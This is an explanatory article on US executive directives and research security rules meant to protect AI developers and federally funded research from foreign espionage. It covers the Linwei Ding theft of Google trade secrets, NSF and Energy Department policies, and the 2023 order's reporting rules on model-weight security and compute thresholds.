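# United States executive directives on protecting the AI sector from foreign espionage

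## What foreign spies want from AI developers, and what a president can order

Since 2021, US presidents have issued directives requiring federal agencies to protect American artificial intelligence (AI) research, and the companies behind it, from foreign spies. Some are executive orders, which the government publishes, and others are memoranda to the security agencies, parts of which stay secret. In an October 2024 memorandum, President Joe Biden made foreign operations against the AI sector a top priority for intelligence gathering. He also ordered agencies to give developers timely information about hackers and spies, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024). President Donald Trump replaced that memorandum in June 2026. His version requires agencies to guard the most advanced models, and the data centers that power them,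 from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

All of these instructions go to government officials. Most of what a spy would want sits on private networks, where company employees look after it, so the agencies are mostly limited to warning, advising and investigating.

### What there is to steal, and how

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Its models' weights, the numbers a trained model consists of, attract the most attention. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can also train the copy further and remove its safeguards. Training methods are harder to guard in one respect, because an engineer can memorize a good idea about training, while stealing weights means moving very large files.

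Designs for chips and data centers matter most to a country that cannot buy the best hardware. US restrictions limit China's access to advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, and Chinese companies are looking for domestic alternatives, as Business Today noted in *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Developers also hold valuable data, including curated training material and logs of customers' queries.

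The most obvious way for foreign spies to get what they want is to hack in from outside. There is also the insider threat, which is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages, whether or not a foreign service recruited that person. A foreign investor in a startup may get technical briefings or a board seat, and a joint research project gives visitors a reason to ask questions. Bloomberg Government reported that the Biden White House named research collaborations and investment schemes among the techniques it expected. A rival can also query a model at scale and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation and requires no break-in. Most of the directives ask for some form of counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign intelligence services, including their recruitment of insiders.

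### The theft at Google

The Linwei Ding case shows in unusual detail how an insider theft works. Google hired Ding in 2019 as an engineer on the software that runs its supercomputing data centers, so Ding had permission to read the kind of documents that were later stolen. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the jury found that Ding stole trade secrets about Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. These secrets covered the systems Google uses to train its models, but the case did not involve the models' weights. Prosecutors' count of the stolen files grew from more than 500 to more than 1,000, and at trial they cited more than 2,000 pages.

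In the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), prosecutors alleged that Ding copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded those to a personal cloud account. This method needed no hacking skill. The uploads began on May 21, 2022 and continued until May 2, 2023. Google restricted the documents to employees whose jobs required them, and it monitored and logged certain transfers off its network. Copying the text into Notes first helped Ding escape immediate detection.

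Prosecutors say that within a month of the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded a separate Chinese company, Zhisuan, and was running it while still employed by Google. That November, Ding circulated a Zhisuan document that mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

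Google did not discover Ding's first uploads until nineteen months after they began. On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files, this time from China, and Google detected the transfer. Six days later Ding told a company investigator that the files were meant as evidence of work done at Google, and signed a statement that all copies were gone. Ding did not mention the thousand files uploaded the year before. At Ding's request, a colleague had also been scanning Ding's badge at the office door so that Ding seemed to be at work in the United States. Google suspended Ding's network access on about December 29, when it learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched its records of Ding's network activity and found the earlier uploads.

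Trial evidence showed that Ding downloaded the stolen documents to a personal computer less than two weeks before resigning on December 26, so the download must have followed the signed statement. Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agents searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for the next day.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit; theft of trade secrets does not. Ding's lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, Bloomberg Government reported in *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). On August 20 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. Reuters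 reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) that Chhabria upheld the theft verdicts but found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that the theft would. Chhabria wrote that the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

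On September 1, Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, put the restitution at nearly $190,000 and the fine at $2,500, though Business Today gave the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On October 19, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on four entities tied to MiraclePlus, the Chinese startup investor that had backed it. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Congress authorized such sanctions in an act that became law in January 2023.

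The case is good evidence that one employee could take confidential designs for most of a year from a company with serious security, but weak evidence about foreign intelligence services, since prosecutors failed to prove that Ding meant to help a government. As The Next Web put it in *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, a commercial recipient in China is not the government of China. Google found the files on its own, in its own records, but for a year and a half it did not know about Ding's job offer, new company and meetings with investors in China. A corporate security team sees little of that kind of activity. An intelligence agency might see more, which is the best argument for requiring agencies to share what they know with developers.

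### The instruments

An executive order is a published, numbered instruction from the president to federal agencies. Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, two days after he signed it. It opens by citing the authority that the Constitution and laws vest in the president. This wording reflects a limit on executive orders, which can direct officials in using powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted but cannot create new ones. Within that limit, the heads of executive departments must comply, and the president can dismiss them if they refuse.

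A national security memorandum is a presidential instruction to the security agencies, abbreviated NSM under Biden and NSPM under Trump. It begins with a list of the officials who must act on it. Trump's current memorandum on AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has fifteen addressees, from the Secretary of State to the National Cyber Director. The director of the National Security Agency is not on the list, but the memorandum gives the agency tasks with deadlines, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). The agency belongs to the Defense Department, whose head the administration calls the Secretary of War. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in 2000 that a presidential memorandum has the same legal effect as an executive order.

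Many memoranda, including the one from October 2024, come with a classified annex, a secret attachment with further instructions. These instructions also bind the agencies, but the public cannot tell how many tasks they include or when those tasks are due. A count of a president's orders based only on the public text may therefore be too low.

An action plan is weaker than a presidential order. It is a policy document listing what the White House would like agencies to do, such as the AI plan the Trump administration released in July 2025. Agencies act on it under powers they already have, or after the president turns a recommendation into an order.

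Orders and memoranda stay in force when a president leaves office, but a successor can revoke them with a signature. Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of the new term. The first section of the October 2024 memorandum, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, cites subsection 4.8 of that order as the reason for writing the memorandum. The memorandum still stayed in force for more than sixteen months after the order was revoked, until Trump rescinded it and replaced it with NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. Revoking a directive therefore does not by itself undo what agencies or presidents have already issued under it. An action plan needs no revocation, because the White House can stop pursuing it.

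### The closing clauses

Executive orders and many memoranda end in nearly identical legal language, which requires officials to carry out the directive "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". The first half means that a statute prevails wherever it conflicts with the president's instruction. The second half limits agencies to the money Congress has given them, since only Congress can appropriate funds and federal law forbids agencies to overspend. If a president orders the FBI to brief every AI developer, the order itself provides no money for agents. The bureau must move people from other work or ask Congress for more funds, and if neither succeeds, it has a lawful reason to do less than the president asked.

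Another standard clause says that the directive creates no right enforceable in court against the United States. Suppose a president orders an agency to warn developers of foreign operations within 90 days, the agency does nothing, and a spy steals the weights of a developer that might have caught the spy with a warning. The developer cannot sue under the directive. Only the president and the White House staff can enforce the deadline directly, though congressional committees can embarrass the agency by questioning it. If their attention shifts, the agency can miss the deadline without consequence.

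### The agencies

A handful of bodies receive most of the work:

- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies.
- The FBI investigates espionage and trade secret theft, and leads counterintelligence inside the United States.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Its AI Security Center works with developers to secure AI systems.
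- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian federal networks and advises private operators of critical infrastructure.
- The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and whose name until June 2025 was the AI Safety Institute.
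- The Energy Department oversees the national laboratories, which do nuclear weapons research and operate some of the world's largest supercomputers.
- The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies with the Treasury in the chair, screens foreign investment for security risks.

### How to tell whether an agency did the work

A tasking is one instruction in a directive, telling a named agency to take an action, usually by a deadline. Its delivery status describes what public evidence shows about the result. "Delivered" means the product is public. "Reported" means an official says the agency did the work, but outsiders cannot inspect it. "Unknown" means there is no public evidence of the result, and "cancelled" means the government withdrew the tasking.

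The October 2024 memorandum is an example of a document that a president ordered and received. Order 14110 gave White House officials 270 days to submit a draft to the president, and Biden signed the final text about three months after that deadline. CSIS, a Washington think tank, described the memorandum as a stated requirement of the order in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Anyone can compare the public text with the order's request.

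Such a check is seldom possible in counterintelligence. If the FBI published a list of the foreign operations it had found against AI companies, the foreign intelligence services would learn which of their agents to withdraw and which had gone unnoticed. Intelligence assessments go to the president and cleared officials, and sometimes to congressional committees that meet in private. Warnings to companies usually stay private too, since few companies want customers to hear that they had a spy inside. The status of these taskings therefore often has to stay "unknown", whether the agency did excellent work or none. That status is more informative when a president ordered an agency to publish something by a certain date, because if no document can be found a year later, the agency probably missed the deadline.

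## Research security rules for universities and national laboratories, 2021 to 2026

Research security rules protect federally funded research from improper foreign influence and theft. They are easier for outsiders to follow than counterintelligence work because agencies have to tell the universities they fund what they require. The current rules go back to the White House's *NSPM-33* (2021), a memorandum that Trump signed on January 14, 2021, six days before his first term ended. It directs agencies to protect government-supported research and development against "foreign government interference and exploitation". The memorandum applies to every field of science, so it covers federally funded AI research without singling it out.

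The memorandum told funding agencies to collect fuller and more uniform disclosures of researchers' outside jobs and funding, especially from abroad. It also promoted persistent identifiers, which are numbers that stay with a researcher for life and let an agency match a grant application to earlier grants and papers even when two people share a name. Any institution that receives more than $50 million a year in federal science funding would have to certify that it runs a research security program.

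### The 1985 directive on open research

None of these instructions makes research results secret, because an older directive prevents it. President Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Those results are to stay unrestricted as far as possible. To control them for security reasons, the government must classify the work. Without classification, an agency can impose restrictions only where a statute provides for them.

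NSPM-33 leaves the rule in NSDD-189 in place and uses its definition of fundamental research. It works through conditions on people and institutions. For example, if an agency funds a professor to look for cheaper ways of training neural networks, NSDD-189 does not let it simply forbid the professor to publish, but the agency can ask who else is paying the professor and refuse the grant if the answer is false.

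A foreign laboratory can read a professor's paper on the day it appears, so the rules can protect only unpublished data, code and drafts, and the fairness of the grant system. The National Science Foundation (NSF) explained its security policy in *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024), which listed early access to unpublished methods among the things foreign governments want.

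### From the memorandum to working rules

The Biden administration kept NSPM-33. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued guidance on the memorandum on January 4, 2022, almost a year after its release. According to COGR, an association of research institutions, the guidance covered disclosure, identifiers, penalties for disclosure violations, the sharing of information about violators, and standards for security programs. In *Valuing Both Open Scientific Inquiry and National Security*, the Association of American Universities (AAU) called the guidance encouraging.

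In August 2022, Congress put much of the policy into law through the CHIPS and Science Act. The act requires researchers to certify that they have completed security training when they apply for federal grants. It also bars members of "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from funded projects. In these programs, a foreign government rewards researchers for conduct such as passing on unpublished work or hiding the arrangement from their employer. Universities with NSF funding must also report gifts and contracts of $50,000 or more from countries of concern, which are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A president could revoke NSPM-33, but only Congress can repeal these requirements, which helps explain why they survived the change of administration in January 2025.

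The rules for security programs took longer. In July 2024 the director of OSTP issued the standard that agencies were to apply, Prabhakar's *Guidelines for Research Security Programs at Covered Institutions* (2024). An institution is covered if its federal research funding averages more than $50 million a year over three years, in 2022 dollars. It must certify that its program has four elements:

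- **Cybersecurity.** A university has to adopt a program consistent with a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within a year after NIST publishes the guide.
- **Foreign travel.** Researchers who travel abroad for work take security training at least once every six years. The institution records their trips if a funder decides that a grant is risky enough.
- **Research security training.** The institution can use the government's modules or write its own course, which must include real examples of behavior that led to an improper or illegal transfer of research.
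- **Export control training.** This applies only to people who work with export-controlled technologies.

The 2022 guidance had also asked for insider threat awareness, which the 2024 elements do not mention by name.

Agencies had six months, until January 9, 2025, to send OSTP and the White House budget office their plans for adopting the standard. Their new policies were to take effect within six months after that, and institutions would then have up to eighteen months to comply. If agencies and institutions had used all the time allowed, the last universities would have certified their programs in January 2027.

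It is not known whether agencies submitted their plans on time. In February 2026, universities were still waiting for agencies to put the certification requirement into effect, according to AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026). Under the guidelines' schedule, the policies should have been in force seven months earlier. The government also had not published the final guidelines on cybersecurity and foreign travel. The deadlines for the NIST-based program and travel training start to run only after it publishes that material.

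The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research, told covered institutions to certify their research security programs starting with applications from January 25, 2026, but later rescinded the notice, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-154 Implementation of NIH Research Security Policies*. *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline*, from the law firm BakerHostetler, warned universities against planning around July 2026, a commonly used date. Each funder's policy starts a separate eighteen-month period, so a university with several funders may face several deadlines.

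Other parts of the policy did arrive. A group of agencies finished common disclosure forms in December 2023, and by February 2026 AAU found all six major research funders using them. Five of the six also announced dates for compulsory training:

| Funder | Training required from | Other main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | May 1, 2025 | Security reviews of grants and loans |
| NSF | December 2, 2025 | Yearly reports on money from countries of concern; case-by-case risk review; planned ban on work with restricted entities |
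| Agriculture Department | December 31, 2025 | Certification that researchers are not in malign talent programs |
| NIH | May 25, 2026 | Published criteria for handling suspected foreign interference |
| NASA | August 5, 2026 | Statutory limits on bilateral projects with China |
| Defense Department | No date announced by February 2026 | Risk reviews of fundamental research; ban on work with listed Chinese military companies |

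Most of these dates come from AAU. The NIH date comes from Lehigh University's *Federal Sponsor Requirements*, and AAU's date for NIH is one day later. Brown University (2026) gives the Agriculture Department's start date as October 10, 2025. According to McKenzie's *Agencies Report on Research Security Progress* (2025), science committee chairman Brian Babin said at a House hearing in December 2025 that institutions had reported "significant confusion about expectations, timelines, and enforcement".

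### An AI proposal at the National Science Foundation

NSF funds basic research in every science, including much of the academic work on AI. The 2022 act and a spending law directed it to consider national security when it awards grants. In response, NSF introduced Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST) in June 2024, a procedure for finding and reducing the risks of individual projects. It began with quantum research in fiscal 2025 and said it might extend TRUST to AI and other fields. Its draft guidance in summer 2026 still described TRUST as a pilot, according to the University of Michigan's *NSF Releases Request for Information Regarding Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures*. It is unclear whether AI proposals go through the whole procedure yet, so the case below is hypothetical. Its steps follow NSF's published rules.

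A professor at a state university asks NSF to fund research on a method for training language models with less computing power. A colleague on the project holds an unpaid visiting post at a Chinese university that the Pentagon lists as a risk for improper technology transfer.

Both applicants must have completed security training in the twelve months before they apply, and they certify that they belong to no malign talent program. They list all their posts and research support, including free equipment or staff. The university keeps a copy of the contract for the visiting post because NSF can ask to see it under its *Important Notice No. 149* (2025).

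The National Science Foundation (NSF) conducts scientific review first, and its security office then examines only the proposals that are close to winning funding, Zhang (2024) explained in *Getting to 'Yes'*. NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and funds over 11,000, and its research security chief, Rebecca Keiser, said her office was "very nervous" about reviewing them all case by case.

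Analysts then check the researchers' current posts against several government lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List of organizations under export restrictions and the Pentagon's lists of Chinese military companies and risky research institutions. The colleague's visiting post is a match. Analysts also look for anything the applicants failed to disclose. If the colleague had left the post off the form, a paper listing the Chinese university as an affiliation could reveal it.

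A team of five or six people from NSF next considers whether the research itself has foreseeable national security uses. Keiser said some cases are obvious, such as a quantum computer that could break standard encryption, but early-stage research is often harder to judge. A method for training language models more cheaply is a hard case because it could help a hospital, a search company or an army.

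If the team sees a problem, NSF negotiates with the university. It might explain its concerns to the researchers, require more frequent reports, or ask the colleague to give up support from the Chinese university. NSF might also consult defense officials about whether the project belongs with them. Keiser said the aim was to "get to 'yes'", because researchers NSF turned away might look for money elsewhere.

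Kelvin Droegemeier, who headed OSTP during Trump's first term, said applicants could get around the procedure by wording their proposals to avoid attention. The worrying parts might then appear only in annual reports, which get less scrutiny. Keiser replied that NSF was teaching its program officers to spot problems, and that they had begun to contact the security office. Keiser said that in the vast majority of those contacts, there was no issue or the researchers could solve it by disclosing more.

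A policy NSF announced on July 8, 2026 would change the outcome for the hypothetical proposal. It would forbid senior researchers on NSF grants to hold a post at a restricted entity, take its research support, or collaborate with it or its employees on the funded work. Universities and researchers would certify compliance when they apply, according to Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*. The colleague would have to resign the visiting post or leave the project, even if the research were harmless. NSF planned to start the policy in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. Research groups were still objecting on December 4 to the restrictions, which McKenzie (2026) called "proposed" in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*.

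The ban would use a list to restrict who may carry out unclassified research together, without any finding about the project, though it would not stop anyone from publishing. Unless a statute provides for it, this restriction is hard to reconcile with NSDD-189, which protects the conduct of fundamental research as well as its publication.

### The Energy Department's laboratories

National laboratories need different rules because they do classified work alongside open science and run supercomputers that can train AI models. Contractors operate most of them as federally funded research and development centers. Under the July 2024 guidelines, a center that passes the $50 million threshold is a covered institution, so it also needs the same four-part program as a university.

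The Energy Department's own rules go further. A 2020 order bars laboratory employees from talent programs run by the governments of countries the department considers a risk. A January 2021 order governs foreign nationals' access to the laboratories' sites, information and technology, even for unclassified work. The CHIPS and Science Act also requires the department to maintain tools such as its science and technology risk matrix, which helps laboratories decide what they can safely share and with whom.

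Universities funded by the department must meet separate requirements. In 2022 the department created an office to check the security risks of the projects it funds, and in 2024 it published a framework for judging grants and loans. It was the first major funder to require training for principal investigators, project managers and people in similar roles. A rule it proposed in June 2024 would require institutions to adopt a policy on conflicts of commitment, meaning outside work that competes with a researcher's main job. An undated table from COGR lists that rule as not yet final.

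The department also has its own intelligence officers, which universities lack. A laboratory can therefore ask counterintelligence staff about a suspicious approach to one of its AI researchers, whereas at a university a compliance officer is more likely to hear of it first. Jay Tilden, who directs the department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence, testified at the December 2025 hearing. He said that the work had improved steadily under both Biden and Trump, but that the government shutdown and stopgap funding were holding it back.

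### Results, costs and objections

The Pentagon has published the clearest figures on the effects of these rules. Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that it ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced that all 30 had cut ties with the foreign entities concerned, and it counted more than 80 related actions. Universities evidently respond quickly when their funding is at stake. The count does not show how many of those ties had led to leaks or would have.

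There is less evidence of actual theft. Babin told the December hearing that people had tried to smuggle federally funded research and sensitive data in and out of the country, but McKenzie's account of the hearing gives no total. Keiser's remark about program officers suggests that serious cases are rare, at least among the cases officers notice and report. A researcher who hides a foreign post well would not appear in either kind of evidence.

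The government pays some of the cost. In July 2024 NSF committed $67 million over five years to the SECURE program, which shares risk information and offers training. Universities pay for their own staff and systems. Emilia Sykes, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that held the December hearing, pointed out that universities pay compliance officers out of indirect costs, the part of a grant that covers overhead. Science agencies were planning to cap indirect costs at 15 percent while asking for more compliance work. NSF's security office had meanwhile lost nearly half its staff, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Research Security Office Working to Rebuild After Staff Losses*.

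Under the False Claims Act, an organization can owe penalties and damages if it knowingly or recklessly makes a false certification to obtain federal money. The law firm Steptoe warned that NSF's July letter does not define research "in collaboration with" a restricted entity. A university may have to guess whether a joint paper, a visiting scholar or a shared dataset counts.

Universities' complaints about conflicting requirements have had some effect. Five funders accept the same short training module, and agency witnesses told Congress that SECURE would help to harmonize the rest. According to Ohio State University, NSF presents its ban partly as a simplification, since it matches the Pentagon's approach and should reduce paperwork. But as UCSF noted, the ban relies on twelve lists, which agencies drew up under different laws and for different purposes. A university can check names against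 lists more easily than it can negotiate a plan for each project, but it loses the chance to argue that a particular collaboration is safe.

The larger dispute is about the collaborations themselves. FABBS's *OSTP Releases Research Security Guidance* (2024) reported that scientists worried even the July 2024 guidelines would harm partnerships abroad, although those guidelines forbid discrimination by national origin and praise open research. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, had warned NSF in 2019 against closing itself off, because foreign-born scientists contribute so much to American research. NSF cited that advice when it launched TRUST. Two years later it stopped trying to balance risks against benefits, and its new lists contain hundreds of Chinese institutions, according to SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, a summary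 of a report in *Science*.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, supported the change, saying that "all federal agencies should follow the lead of the Pentagon and NSF" (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). A House bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, would apply a similar ban to all federal research awards. The White House budget office proposed a grants rule that could reach further by forbidding spending on work with entire countries unless a statute or an agency head allowed it, according to APS's *Comment on Office of Management and Budget proposed rule*. In late November, a temporary spending law was blocking that rule, AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reported.

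Opponents of NSF's plans have won some concessions. The University of California urged the agency not to finalize its draft guidance, citing the effects on international collaboration among other problems. A federation of biology societies responded more mildly, supporting stronger security but warning that several provisions could work against it (Neely, 2026, *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance*). By December, McKenzie reported, NSF had dropped some of its most controversial proposals and kept a weaker version of the limits on partnerships.

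For AI, the case for a list-based ban is strongest when a partner would see code, data or results long before publication. The case is weaker for a joint paper on a method that will be published within months, because the restricted university could read the result anyway and the American team would lose a collaborator.

### Why private developers fall outside the rules

The July 2024 guidelines apply to universities, nonprofit research institutions and federally funded research centers. They do not cover companies, even those that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money, although they encourage agencies to set similar requirements for such companies. A frontier developer that trains models with its investors' money has no grant to which an agency could attach conditions.

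Small companies are a partial exception, because since 2022 agencies have had to check the foreign ties and ownership of firms that apply to the government's two main research programs for small business. An AI startup that applies may therefore undergo a federal security check that a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can avoid. NSF's planned ban would also apply to companies, but only those that take NSF money.

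A professor with an NSF grant who became chief executive of a Chinese company would have to disclose the position to NSF. Linwei Ding, the defendant in the Google case, had to make the equivalent disclosure only to Google, and he never did. A federal form might not have stopped him, since he signed a false statement for Google's investigator. But knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency can be a crime in itself, and prosecutors would not have needed to prove that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, which they failed to prove in their espionage case.

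## The 2023 order that made developers report how they protect model weights

Private developers fall outside the research security rules, so the Biden administration first asked them for voluntary commitments on AI safety. Seven developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in July 2023. They promised to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property and to limit access to employees whose jobs required it. They also promised an insider threat program that matched the protection of their most valuable trade secrets, according to JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*.

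GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* linked the commitments' emphasis on model weights to official warnings about China. Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA, and Nathaniel Fick, the US cyberspace ambassador, had warned that adversaries might try to steal leading companies' models. Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser, said the government had already briefed leading developers on cybersecurity. By late October, fifteen companies had made the commitments, according to the White House (2023).

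The commitments carried no penalty for a company that broke them, and the promise about weights left out chip designs and training methods. Limiting access by job also does not stop theft by employees who need the material for their work. Google, which signed the commitments, already limited access to the files that Linwei Ding stole, but Ding's job required access to them.

### What section 4.2 required

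On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made security reporting mandatory for developers. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry in the interest of national defense.

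The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), is useful in many contexts, and could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks include helping amateurs build biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. A model with safeguards against misuse still meets the definition, which is sensible because a thief could remove them.

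Companies had to report on:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers, who might want to tamper with a model rather than copy it;
- who owned and who possessed the weights, and the physical and cybersecurity measures that guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for a system's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done about them.

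Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, even if they did not train a model on it.

In a separate part of section 4.2, Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities. These rules were to be based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law on national emergencies, rather than the DPA.

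### The computing threshold

Nobody knows exactly what a model can do before training it, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for capability. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

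Engineers usually estimate the total with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. When a model processes a token during training, it performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

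Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is 38 percent of the threshold, so the developer has nothing to report about the model. It could train the same model on up to about 41 trillion tokens before crossing the line. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens is over it:

6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁶

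The order set the threshold for clusters at a theoretical speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, in a single data center with fast internal connections. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Real training takes longer because chips rarely reach their theoretical limit. *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cites Nvidia's figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second for its H100 chip. At that speed, about 50,000 chips would reach the threshold. Nvidia's figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Without it, the number of chips roughly doubles.

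A computing threshold is easy to check against a training plan, but it is a poor way to identify the models whose weights a spy would want. Even if the developer of the 405-billion-parameter model kept its weights secret and a rival might pay a great deal for them, the order would not require the developer to report how it protected them. In September 2024, Commerce acknowledged that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold, so the early reports would have dealt largely with models that companies were planning or still training.

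### The survey and the unfinished rule

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at a Hoover Institution event that the administration was preparing to use the DPA to make companies disclose large training projects, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also handles export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning these models. Three days later, the White House announced that agencies had used the DPA to compel reports.

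BIS later wrote that it had collected the information. The law keeps companies' answers confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies answered fully or what the government learned about their security.

The order also called for information "on an ongoing basis", which one survey could not provide. On September 9, 2024, BIS proposed regular reporting. The proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), appeared in the Federal Register two days later.

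A developer that planned in March to begin a training run above the threshold in September would have to email BIS a notice by April 15, because each quarterly notice covered plans for the next six months. BIS would then send questions about training, the protection of weights and red-team results. The company would have 30 days to reply, 14 days to correct an incomplete reply and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. After its last qualifying activity, it would have to confirm for seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing to report.

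The proposal kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models and left biological models to a separate survey. Clusters no longer had to be in a single data center to be reportable, but the minimum connection speed between their machines was higher. BIS estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours for each of fifteen companies, which is a small burden for developers that spend billions of dollars on computing.

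The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. An annual report could arrive after a company had trained a model and put it on the market, so the government would have lost much of its early warning. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, Chaudhry (2024) asked on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, for fuller reports on red-teaming and safety practices, a registry of large collections of chips, and a confidential channel for employees. Such a channel could have exposed a company whose security was worse than it reported. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported the proposal in *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) but urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly.

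Comments closed on October 11. BIS had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which cancelled the requirement for regular reports. BIS had taken more than ten months to publish a proposal, and then had just over three months to read the comments and write a final version.

### Reporting without a security standard

Section 4.2 required companies to report their security measures but set no minimum standard for them. A developer that kept its weights on a server open to every employee could fully comply by reporting that accurately. Elsewhere in the order, Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology 270 days to write secure development practices for these models, but only as guidelines.

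The reports could still have been useful. BIS said they would help the government decide which models were secure enough for defense products and whether it needed to act against theft. Counterintelligence officers could also have used them to see who held the most valuable weights and how those weights were protected, and so which companies to warn first. A company that has to describe its defenses to a federal agency may notice that they are weak.

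Written answers are a weak test of security, though. Google could truthfully have described its access limits and logging without revealing the gap Ding exploited. The DPA lets the government inspect premises and take sworn testimony, but the proposed rule provided only for written questions and replies.

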